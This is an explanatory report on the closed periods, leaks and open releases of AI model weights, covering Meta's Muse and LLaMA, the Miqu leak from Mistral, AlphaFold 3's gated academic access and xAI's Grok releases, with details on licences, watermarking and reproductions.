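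In 2026 Meta turned to closed releases with its Muse models, then partly returned to open ones. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, meaning that it was trained to imitate the larger model. According to Hugging Face (2026), its licence is Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use. Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open source alongside the model (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). In *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Constellation Research quotes the essay's case for "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and suspects that Zuckerberg mostly wanted to be part of the conversation.

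The weights of a much larger model followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 408 gigabytes, and Meta says the model can run on high-end Apple desktop computers. It appears to be the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 that Meta had promised in August. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reported that Meta gave the model extra safety training and checked it against internal risk thresholds before publication. The published weights therefore probably differ from those behind the paid service.

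As of early December 2026, anyone can download Meta's Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, but the company has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, who represents Meta on AI, cited security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

### Did the leak make Meta more open?

The leak may have influenced Meta's decision to release Llama 2 more openly. Llama 2 came out less than five months after the leak, and by then Meta had seen outsiders improve LLaMA at no cost to the company. If the weights were going to circulate anyway, restricting access would mostly inconvenience people who followed the rules.

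Meta was already leaning toward openness before the leak. On the day it announced LLaMA, Zuckerberg wrote that "Meta is committed to this open model of research", as Fortune (2023) reported, and the company told Vice that it had shared earlier language models with researchers the same way. Clark saw a commercial motive, believing that Meta was using open access to distinguish itself from its rivals. After the leak, Meta said it would continue its open research practices, according to Fortune, but it also sent takedown notices. This looks more like a defense of its existing policy than a change of mind.

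Sharing weights with researchers is much more limited than letting any business use them. At most, the leak may have helped Meta take that further step, or take it sooner. Meta later closed its best models even though nobody could undo the 2023 leak, which is evidence against a lasting effect. Meta's commercial position and its view of the risks explain the later changes better.

### Torrents as archives

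In 2023 people used torrents to spread LLaMA against its developer's wishes. By 2026 hobbyists were also using them to preserve models that developers had published freely. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises a service that mirrors open models from Hugging Face, so they stay available if the site removes them. The service lists more than 669,000 eligible models. Each file comes with the fingerprint that Hugging Face calculated for it, so users can check that the copy is unaltered. According to 0dev's *Llama.garden Introduces BitTorrent and Web Seeds for Decentralized LLM Distribution*, a similar project called llama.garden ties each torrent to a particular version of the model on Hugging Face and uses ordinary web servers to speed up the first downloads.

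Legal pressure on hosting sites gives people a reason to build such archives. The Heretic project, which distributes altered versions of open models, removed everything it had derived from Llama after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* (2026). The project then announced plans to distribute its models without relying on any single provider. Meta can evidently still enforce its licence against a publisher it can identify, even when it released the original weights openly.

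Pirate Face cannot guarantee that its torrents "can never be taken down," because a torrent lasts only as long as somebody keeps a complete copy online, and large models take up a lot of disk space. The site's listing showed one person sharing the 765-gigabyte DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and nine sharing a model of less than one gigabyte. The site currently accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face, so it does more to protect open releases from later removal than to help anyone publish a stolen model.

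## Miqu, 2024: a Mistral model passed on by a customer's employee

On 28 January 2024 a Hugging Face user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b without saying who had made it. Three days later Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and that a customer's employee had leaked it. As with LLaMA, the leak came from someone with access to a legitimate copy, but Mistral had given copies to businesses rather than researchers and had watermarked the one that leaked.

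Miqu Dev posted only quantised copies, with their weights rounded to fewer bits. The user's page (miqudev, in *miqu-1-70b*) lists three files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. For a model with 69 billion parameters, these sizes work out to about 3.0, 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight. According to VentureBeat, an anonymous 4chan user, possibly Miqu Dev, posted a link to the files the same day.

### Tracing the files to Mistral

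Mistral's best model at the time was Mistral Medium, which it sold only through an API. On 11 December 2023, Willison described it in *Mixtral of experts* as a closed model on a new platform that still had a waiting list. Many people therefore wondered whether Miqu was a stolen copy of Mistral Medium.

The first clue to the model's origin was its prompt format, which was the same as for Mistral's models, according to Miqu Dev's page. The second was its name. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, asked on LinkedIn whether it stood for "MIstral QUantized". Neither clue proved much, since anyone can choose a name or train a model to use Mistral's format.

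The model's answers were better evidence. Dataconomy (2024) reported that a user had questioned both Miqu and Mistral Medium, which was available on the website Perplexity Labs, and found that their answers matched. Later research supports this kind of comparison. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* reports that a program trained to recognise the writing of five chatbots named the right one 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But a model trained on another's answers can pick up its style, as Alpaca did with text-davinci-003, so the resemblance alone could not rule out an imitation.

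A hobbyist called Nexesenex examined the model's files and pointed out in *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, on Hugging Face, that Miqu accepted 32,000 tokens at a time, eight times as many as Llama 2. Nexesenex also pointed out that a setting called theta was 1,000,000 in Miqu, compared with 10,000 in Llama 2. Llama models track word order by rotating some of the numbers that represent each token, and theta controls how slowly the slowest rotations turn.

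Nexesenex then ran the smallest file on Wikipedia text at different theta settings and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity was 4.65 at a theta of 1,000,000 and 5.34 at 10,000. Lower is better, so the model's training had evidently used the higher setting. Meta's Code Llama also has a high theta, but its version of the same size did much worse on this text. The results made it unlikely that Miqu was an ordinary fine-tune of Llama 2, and its 32,000-token limit matched that of Mixtral, which Mistral had published the month before. Nexesenex also found Miqu's French unusually good.

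### Test scores

Early test results added to the excitement. Second State quotes a user who placed Miqu just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to 80 two-part questions. The user gave no MT-Bench score but reported about 61% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. TechBriefly (2024) reported another user's result on EQ-Bench, in which a model rates how strongly characters in a dialogue feel various emotions. Miqu scored 83.5, above Mistral Medium and close to GPT-4.

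These results are weak evidence of where the model came from. Miqu scored below Mistral Medium on one test and above it on the other, and in both cases the figures came from a single user's post. MT-Bench scores also depend on how GPT-4 rates the answers, while EQ-Bench tests one narrow skill. Nobody outside Mistral could check whether the test questions had been in the training data.

Miqu's scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, depended heavily on the test method. A user called 152334H, who had converted the largest file back to 16 bits, measured 74.0% with no worked examples. The same copy scored 75.5% with five examples on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Nexesenex got only 47% from the smallest file. Rounding probably explains little of this gap, because Nexesenex's own 3-bit copies scored only about 50%. Nexesenex used different software and just 313 questions,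 so chance alone could have shifted the result by five or six points in either direction.

### What Mensch confirmed

Mensch confirmed where the model came from in a post on X on 31 January, which VentureBeat reproduced. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, ended on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B.

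The leaked model was therefore not the Mistral Medium that people were paying for in January 2024, though it may have been an early version. Nexesenex called it "Mistral Medium Alpha", and many hobbyists also assumed it was an early version. Mensch did not confirm this, and two separate models that Mistral had trained on similar data could well give similar answers. If the leaked model was separate, the leak did not expose Mistral Medium.

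Mensch also revealed that customers had held the weights. He wrote that Mistral had distributed the old model "quite openly", which suggests that several companies had it. These weights were gated, in the sense used for LLaMA, although Mistral was selling its newest closed model only through an API. A regulator who looked only at that API would have concluded that no outsider had a copy of any closed Mistral model.

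A business such as a bank or hospital may want its own copy of a model so that it can keep confidential records off another company's servers and keep using the model if the developer withdraws the service. But each customer then has to protect the file from its own staff. If 100 people across all the customers could reach the file, and each independently had a 1 in 200 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer can expect a leak eventually even if it trusts every customer.

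It is unclear whether the employee had the full 16-bit weights. Mistral may have supplied a rounded copy, or someone at the customer may have made one. Nexesenex thought the smallest file probably came directly from a 16-bit original, which would mean that whoever made it had a better version than the public ever got.

### 48 days or 123 days

The time to public weights depends on which model's first availability starts the count.

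| Start date | What happened then | Days to 28 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | Mistral offered Mistral Medium through its API | 48 |
| 27 September 2023 | Mistral released Mistral 7B and finished pretraining the model that later leaked | 123 |

The 48-day count is right only if Miqu counts as a version of Mistral Medium. The longer count is for the correct model but probably starts too early, because Mistral did not say when the first customer received that model. Customers had held it for at most 123 days when it leaked, unless they got an unfinished version.

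In any comparison with other gated models, I would say that Mistral's model took "at most 123 days" to leak. LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta opened applications to researchers. Mistral chose a few customers, and its model may have taken several times longer to leak, as one would expect with fewer recipients. Two cases are too few to establish that pattern.

### What the watermark could do

A watermark in a model is a hidden mark that lets the developer recognise a copy. Mensch did not say how Mistral's worked, but one way is to change the weights slightly. The developer picks, say, a million weights and draws up a secret list of plus and minus signs for each customer. In that customer's copy, it raises every weight marked plus by a tiny amount, ε, and lowers every weight marked minus by the same amount. The changes are too small to noticeably affect the model's answers.

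If a copy appears online, the developer compares it with the unmarked original and calculates a score for each customer:

score = average of sign × (leaked weight − original weight)

The score is close to ε for the customer whose list matches and close to zero for the others, whose pluses and minuses mostly cancel.

A mark like this can survive quantisation. If rounding adds random errors 100 times as large as ε, averaging over a million weights shrinks them by a factor of 1,000 (the square root of a million) to about a tenth of ε, so the correct customer still stands out clearly. This would fit Mensch's description of the leaked copy as both quantised and watermarked.

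If each customer's copy has a different watermark, the developer can trace a leaked copy to a company, but not to an employee unless each person's copy is marked separately. A mark shared by all customers shows only that the model is Mistral's. Mensch knew within three days that the source was a customer's employee. Mistral may have used the watermark to work out which customer to ask, or the customer may have admitted the leak.

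Like the signed download links in the LLaMA leak, a watermark can help trace a leak but does not stop people from copying or running the model. The mark also weakens when hobbyists merge the model with others, just as merging diluted NovelAI's weights.

### Restored copies and descendants

Quantised files are convenient to run but awkward to modify, because most training and merging software expects 16-bit numbers. According to Featherless' *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), 152334H had published a 16-bit version by 30 January. The next day, Mensch confirmed whose model it was.

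A quantised file stores a short code for each weight, and a scale and an offset for each small block of weights. To convert it, a program multiplies each code by its block's scale, applies the offset and writes the result as a 16-bit number. Miqu's file grew from 49 gigabytes to about 138 without regaining the detail lost in rounding. The weights also have to be in the right order, and 152334H claimed only to have arranged them "less wrongly" than an earlier attempt.

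152334H tested the conversion by giving the converted model and the 5-bit file the same request for elaborate prose about a catgirl. The two outputs began with the same words but diverged before the end of the first sentence. Small numerical differences can cause this, since one different token affects all the text that follows. 152334H did not have Mistral's original model, so the test could not show how close either version was to it.

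Others started building on the converted copy at once. Featherless' *NeverSleep/MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) dates one experimental fine-tune to 31 January. The maker of another, Senku-70B, reported a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench on Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, slightly above the 83.5 that a user had reported for Miqu. According to Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF*, the creator of miquliz stacked alternating groups of layers from Miqu and another 70-billion-parameter model, rather than averaging their weights, to make a 120-billion-parameter model with 137 layers.

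152334H later added a licence forbidding anyone to merge the model without permission. The page nevertheless lists 50 merges and 25 fine-tunes. The licence may have carried little authority because 152334H had no evident right to distribute the weights.

Nexesenex instead made the files even smaller. The smallest versions, at less than 2 bits per weight, fitted on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so many more people could run them, but they were noticeably worse. An early one scored 78% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, compared with 86.5% for Miqu Dev's smallest file.

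Some models derived from Miqu were still in use in October 2025, when far better open models were available, including from Mistral itself. At that time, a Hugging Face collection by synergy-float showed about 8,900 recent downloads for one derivative, Midnight-Miqu.

### Why Mistral left the files up

Mensch proposed an edit to the model's Hugging Face page, titled "Might consider attribution", but did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model. The file history on miqudev's page shows that the edit was accepted. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* described this as a joke and reported no sign of a plan to take the files down. All three files were still there in April 2025.

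Mistral never gave a full explanation, but it had little to gain from having the model removed. The model was old, and Mensch wrote that the company had made good progress since. Copies were already on other people's computers. When one user asked for the model's removal in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. Meta had sent takedown notices over LLaMA without getting the weights back.

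A legal campaign could also have annoyed the developers Mistral wanted as users. The company had released Mixtral by posting a torrent link with no explanation, and some people suspected it of leaking Miqu on purpose. A good-humoured comment did Mistral no harm and brought it some credit for the model. A company might have reacted very differently if its newest product had leaked.

### Mistral's releases up to 2026

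Mistral went on selling some models closed and publishing others. The size names, Medium and Large, are a poor guide to which were which.

| Model | First offered | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | December 2023 | API |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Open weights for research and non-commercial use; paid API for commercial use |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | API, or a copy on a customer's own hardware |
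| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Open weights, modified MIT licence |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | API, then open weights 23 days later |

Mistral's arrangement for Medium 3 most resembles the one that led to the Miqu leak. Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, called the model proprietary but noted that customers could host it themselves on four or more graphics cards. The leak evidently did not persuade Mistral to stop letting customers run closed models on their own machines. If any of these customers' copies has leaked since, it has attracted far less attention than Miqu did.

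Mistral (2026) describes a later "Medium" model, Medium 3.5, as open-weight and dates it to 28 April. The company announced the downloadable weights and the hosted service together, so the model had no closed period. It has 128 billion parameters, and its licence makes exceptions for companies with large revenues. Medium 3.5 is a new model that replaced Medium 3.1, so its release did not open the original Mistral Medium or Medium 3, whose weights Mistral does not appear to have published.

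Mistral deprecated Medium 3.5 on 31 October and told customers to use Large 4 for new work. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running the old model. Being able to keep using a model is part of the commercial case for openness. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral was pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

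Mistral released Large 4 in stages over about three weeks. On 6 October it opened a preview through its API and promised the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested the model with fewer restrictions on what it would do. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gave 27 October as the planned date for the weights. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that they came out on 29 October, along with an official quantised version that still needs four high-end data-centre graphics cards.

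Mistral trained the previewed model for three more weeks before publishing it, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, from 28% to 41%. By Mistral's own measurements, its refusal rate for malicious cyber requests also rose, from 95% to 97%. The 23 days are therefore the time between the preview and the release of an improved successor. The preview's exact weights remain private.

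## AlphaFold 3, 2024: a server-only model opened to academics

On 8 May 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, launched AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of biological molecules. Like Mistral with Large 4, it first offered the model only through a hosted service. Six months later it started giving the weights to academics who applied for them, but it has never released them to the public.

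### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 predicted that shape from the order of the amino acids, and the company published its code and weights. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and ligands, which are small molecules, including many drugs, that attach to proteins.

The user enters a list of molecules. The program looks up related sequences from other organisms, and a neural network builds a table of roughly how each pair of building blocks relates in space. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024), another network then starts from a random cloud of atoms and moves them step by step into a structure, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. The result varies somewhat with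 the random start, so researchers usually run the model several times and keep the structure with the highest confidence score.

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, tested the model on PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins, each with a ligand attached. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand's atoms were typically within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. AlphaFold 3 got about 76% right. It easily beat Vina, a standard program, even though Vina could use the protein's measured structure and AlphaFold 3 could not. In 4.4% of cases, AlphaFold 3 got a molecule's handedness (which of two mirror-image forms it takes) wrong, an error that matters for drug design.

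### Ten predictions a day

The paper appeared in Nature with pseudocode outlining the algorithms but no working code or weights. Outside researchers could use AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial research, which allowed ten predictions a day and offered a short list of ligands. Fraser Lab, a structural biology group in San Francisco, complained that the list contained only 20 natural metabolites and ions. Outside researchers could not try the model on a new drug candidate, although its accuracy with drug-like molecules was one of the paper's main claims. The daily limit had risen to 30 by 2025, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*.

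Google DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3 mainly for commercial reasons. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun off from DeepMind, had helped develop the model and was already using it with pharmaceutical firms. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, cited Isomorphic's drug work when explaining the restrictions.

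The company also addressed biosecurity at the launch. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) describes how it consulted more than 50 experts, in fields from DNA synthesis and virology to national security, about the possible benefits and risks of its AlphaFold models. One worry was that AI could help someone design a more harmful pathogen. The company answered that AlphaFold predicts the structures of molecules and does not design new ones, and that structures for a number of viruses were already public. It concluded that AlphaFold 3 could be "safely released" and added no material risk compared with other available tools. John Jumper, who helped create AlphaFold, told Fortune (2024) that the benefits far outweighed any marginal risk.

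This is hardly an argument for withholding the weights. The company did use the server to try blocking a small number of viral protein sequences, which it could not have enforced on copies that users ran themselves. But Griffin and colleagues presented the filter as an experiment for more powerful future models, and gave no biosecurity reason for keeping AlphaFold 3's weights private.

### The scientists' letter

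Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, recalls in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* that emails were "flying" between researchers within an hour of publication. Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight other scientists objected in an open letter to Nature, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that outsiders could not check the results or build on them as they had with AlphaFold 2. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The group accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but argued that such a limited disclosure belonged on a company website rather than in a scientific journal.

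The server's limit of ten predictions a day made some of the tests impractical for one user to repeat. For antibodies, Abramson and colleagues ran the model from 1,000 random starts on each of 71 structures, or 71,000 runs in all. If each prediction counted as one run, a single user would have needed 7,100 days, more than 19 years. Ten thousand users could have finished these runs in a day, but they still could not have tested the claims about new drugs.

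Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor-in-chief, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code, after weighing factors that include biosecurity, and then arranges an alternative such as pseudocode. An opinion piece in Undark pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason for limiting access. DeepMind had also just declared the model safe to release, which makes Skipper's explanation less convincing.

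Some readers took the company's side, including a Retraction Watch commenter who preferred restricted publication to firms keeping their advances secret. Isomorphic did publish much less about its next system, so the concern is reasonable, but it is not a reason to deny reviewers confidential access to the code.

By 14 May, six days after the launch, the company had promised on X to release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months, as Wankowicz and colleagues noted in an early version of their letter. More than 500 scientists had signed the letter before the promise, and over 1,000 had by the end of the month. The letter probably at least brought the decision forward. The scientists had two advantages that people who object to a closed chatbot rarely have. The company wanted their respect, and they could appeal to the journal's written rules.

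### The November release

On 11 November 2024 the company published AlphaFold 3's code on GitHub and began taking requests for the weights. This was 187 days after the launch and a few days before the company's own deadline.

Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use under the Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0 licence, one of the two that NovelAI used for its old image model. The code runs a trained model but does not include the software for training a new one. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature on 27 November, reports the code release but does not mention the weights.

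The weights had much stricter terms. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* code repository, researchers must request them through a form, and the company grants access "at Google’s sole discretion", aiming to reply within two or three working days. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* quotes Nature's report that at first only scientists with an academic affiliation could get them. The terms restrict both the weights and the model's predictions to non-commercial use by or for universities, charities, government bodies and similar organisations. Recipients may not pass the file on, since the repository's instructions allow people to use the weights only if they got them directly from Google.

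These weights are gated, even though many people called the release open-source. Unlike Meta with Llama 3.1, Google decides who gets AlphaFold 3, and it does not let drug companies use the model for their own work. The 187 days are therefore the time to a gated release. By 5 December 2026, 941 days had passed without a public release of the weights.

### Reproductions by other groups

By November 2024 other groups had already built similar models, as outsiders had done with GPT-2 in 2019. Wankowicz and colleagues had warned that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and it took about four. The data was less of an obstacle because Abramson and colleagues had used public sources, chiefly the Protein Data Bank, an archive of experimentally measured structures.

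| Model | Developer | Release | Licence | Accuracy reported by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Non-commercial | Comparable to AlphaFold 3 on common ligands, proteins, DNA and RNA |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | Non-commercial at first, later Apache 2.0 | 77% on PoseBusters, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 |
| Protenix | ByteDance | Autumn 2024 | Non-commercial at first, later Apache 2.0 | About level with AlphaFold 3 on ligands |
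| Boltz-1 | Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | November 2024 | MIT licence, which allows commercial use | Similar to AlphaFold 3 overall |

Chai-1's lead of one percentage point is about four of the 428 structures, so it could easily be chance. All four developers also tested their own models, but it is unlikely that all of them badly overstated their results, since anyone could download the models and check.

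The licences mattered more than small differences in accuracy. Boltz-1 appeared about a week after Google began sending weights to academics, and drug companies could use it without permission. Google could still withhold AlphaFold 3 from Isomorphic's competitors, but they now had a free substitute.

The closed period effectively ended in August or September 2024, after about four months, for university biologists who only wanted good predictions. It ended in November for drug companies, although Google's terms still barred them from using AlphaFold 3 itself. The reproductions were less useful for checking the Nature paper. A high score for Chai-1 makes a similar score for AlphaFold 3 more believable, but confirming that AlphaFold 3 performs as its developers reported requires testing the original model.

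The reproductions may also have performed slightly worse than AlphaFold 3 for some time. In February 2026, Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, first published by Nature, described models built after AlphaFold 3 as having "come close to fully matching its performance". By then Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, could also predict how strongly a potential drug binds to a protein.

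Researchers can now use Google's code without Google's weights. The Hugging Face page *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* provides seven models from other developers, converted to run in a modified version of AlphaFold 3's program. The modified program is on the GitHub account of Sergey Ovchinnikov, one of the ten scientists who wrote to Nature.

### The gated weights and newer models in 2026

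There seems to be no public report that AlphaFold 3's weights have leaked, although Google has been giving them out for more than two years. LLaMA leaked within a week after Meta offered it to researchers, and AlphaFold 3's file is much smaller, at roughly a gigabyte. Closer vetting may explain part of the difference, but lack of demand probably explains more. Academics can get the file by asking, most hobbyists have no use for it, and a drug company would take a legal risk to get something it can largely replace for free. The file may still have spread privately a little further than Google intended.

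Google DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported in August 2026 that some members had left and others had moved to Isomorphic or other Google projects. The server and the public database of predictions stayed online. Giving AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. John Moult, who co-founded the field's main prediction contest, doubted the breakup would do much harm, "because other people are now doing it, too".

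Other groups have kept publishing open models. OpenFold3, described in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, came out in preview in October 2025. In May 2026, Biohub released ESMFold2, which predicts the structures of proteins and larger complexes (Biohub, 2026). In August, the OpenBind project released a fully open-source model along with 717 new structures of proteins with ligands attached (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). The structures give researchers a fresh test for all such models.

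Isomorphic Labs has kept its newest drug-design system, IsoDDE, private. When it announced the system on 10 February 2026, the company said IsoDDE had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of protein-ligand predictions. It published a 27-page report on the results but very little about the method. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who works on open versions of AlphaFold, told Scientific American that the advance was "on the scale of an AlphaFold4" but that "we know nothing of the details".

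IsoDDE may stay ahead for longer than AlphaFold 3 did. Other groups caught up with AlphaFold 3 in months largely because the Nature paper described how it worked, and Isomorphic has no plans to publish an equivalent description of IsoDDE. But Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential to IsoDDE's results and expects large gains from existing public data.

Google DeepMind has also become more selective about access to its biology models. *Our approach to bioresilience*, which it published with Isomorphic in July 2026, offers DeepMind's latest AI systems to "trusted researchers" for work on vaccines and other countermeasures. Isomorphic has a unit that would use IsoDDE on behalf of governments and non-profit organisations during an outbreak. The two companies now list preventing misuse among the programme's aims, whereas in 2024 the stated reason for limiting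 AlphaFold 3 was to protect Isomorphic's business.

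## Grok, 2023 to 2026: old models opened by choice, and a missed date

Google DeepMind gave AlphaFold 3's weights only to academics, and only after scientists had complained in public. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, founded in 2023, has let anyone download two versions of its chatbot Grok, though nobody outside the company could require it to. Musk also promised the weights of a third version, Grok 3, for about February 2026, but xAI had not released them by early December.

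People first used Grok through the social network X, which Musk owns, and developers got an API in November 2024. Meanwhile, xAI kept the weights on its own servers, and none of the three models seems to have leaked, so xAI could decide when to make the weights public.

| Model | First offered | Weights published | Days closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 3 November 2023 | 17 March 2024 (base model only) | 135 |
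| Grok 2 | 13 August 2024 | 23 August 2025 | 375 |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | Not by 5 December 2026 | At least 656 |

### Grok-1: the base model without the chatbot

xAI announced Grok in November 2023 and at first let a limited number of paying X users try it. On Monday 11 March 2024 Musk pledged to open the model within the week. The weights came out that Sunday as a torrent.

xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* describes the file as the "raw base model checkpoint" from pretraining, which had ended in October 2023, before the public had heard of Grok. LLaMA had also been a base model. X subscribers had been using a version that xAI had trained further to hold a conversation, and xAI did not release those weights. Data Phoenix's *xAI is releasing the base model weights and network architecture of Grok-1* pointed out that anyone who wanted a chatbot would have to do the additional training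 themselves.

The 135 days therefore run from the launch of one version to the publication of another. xAI does not appear to have published the tuned Grok-1. If so, that version has been closed for 1,128 days so far.

Turning the base model into a chatbot was also much harder than it had been with LLaMA. The Stanford team used eight graphics cards to make Alpaca from a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program stores several extra numbers for each parameter while adjusting it. Grok-1 would therefore need about 5,000 gigabytes, or 63 cards with 80 gigabytes each. Methods that need less memory train only a small add-on, but they still have to load the whole model.

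The licence was generous by comparison. xAI used Apache 2.0, which a developer cannot revoke for people who keep to its terms.

When xAI published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024, the model was still the base of its current product. The company announced Grok-1.5 on 28 March, 11 days later, so it must have known that a better model was nearly ready. Even so, Grok-1 is often taken as the first case of xAI opening an outdated model. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), for example, describes a pattern of publishing the previous generation once a newer one is stable.

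### Grok 2: a year-old model under a restrictive licence

When xAI presented Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said the company would open each version once the next was "fully out", according to The Independent. He said it would open Grok 2 when Grok 3 was stable, "probably within a few months". xAI has not applied this rule consistently, since it seems never to have opened Grok-1.5.

Grok 2's release took six months rather than a few. In early August 2025, just after OpenAI had returned to open weights with its gpt-oss models, Musk wrote that it was "high time" to open Grok 2 and promised to do so the following week. He added that the team had been "fighting fires", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Says xAI Will Open Source Grok 2 Chatbot*. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 23 August, about a week later than promised. By then xAI had been selling Grok 4 for six weeks, so Grok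 2 was two generations behind.

It is not certain which version xAI published. Musk called it Grok 2.5 and "our best model last year", while xAI calls it Grok 2 on its Hugging Face page and says only that it trained and used the model in 2024. xAI never announced a Grok 2.5 on its news page, but on 12 December 2024 it announced that Grok had become faster and better at other languages. If the published version includes that update, it had been closed for 254 days rather than 375.

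Either way, this was a working chatbot, unlike the Grok-1 file. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher cited by Analytics India Magazine, described it as a full-sized model that xAI had used in production. Outsiders could study roughly the same model that the public had used.

xAI attached many more conditions this time. xAI (2025) wrote its own licence, last updated on 4 November 2025, and made it revocable. Research and non-commercial use are free. Companies may use the model commercially if they follow xAI's acceptable use policy, so their permission depends on a separate document that xAI controls. Users may fine-tune Grok 2 but may not use the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose models. A later clause places no restrictions on the use of outputs, which is hard to reconcile with that ban.

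The licence conditions drew criticism at once. Çıtak (2025), in *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face*, reported an objection to "anti-competitive terms". The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry records no information about the training data and no training code, and notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not recognise the licence. Grok 2 has open weights, but Musk's description of it as open source was an exaggeration.

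xAI's right to revoke the licence gives it some power over companies that use Grok 2 openly. Anyone who breaks the terms must stop using the model and delete every copy, but xAI would have to find those copies to enforce this.

### Grok 3: more than nine months late

On 23 August 2025, Musk announced Grok 2's release and wrote in the same post that xAI would open Grok 3 "in about 6 months", which meant about 23 February 2026. On 8 February, a user on X asked whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and Musk answered "Yes". TechBriefly took this as confirmation of the earlier pledge, though Musk's answer confirmed only the intention and not the date.

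xAI's website and GitHub account are not enough to establish whether it has since kept the promise. The company changed its name twice in 2026, first to SpaceXAI and then, on its website, to SpaceXSI. The website lists the company's posts from November 2023 to 11 November 2026, and none of them announces Grok 3's weights. On GitHub, SpaceXAI had nine public repositories in September 2026, and Grok-1 was the only model among them. But Grok 2's weights don't appear in either place, even though the company released them on Hugging Face.

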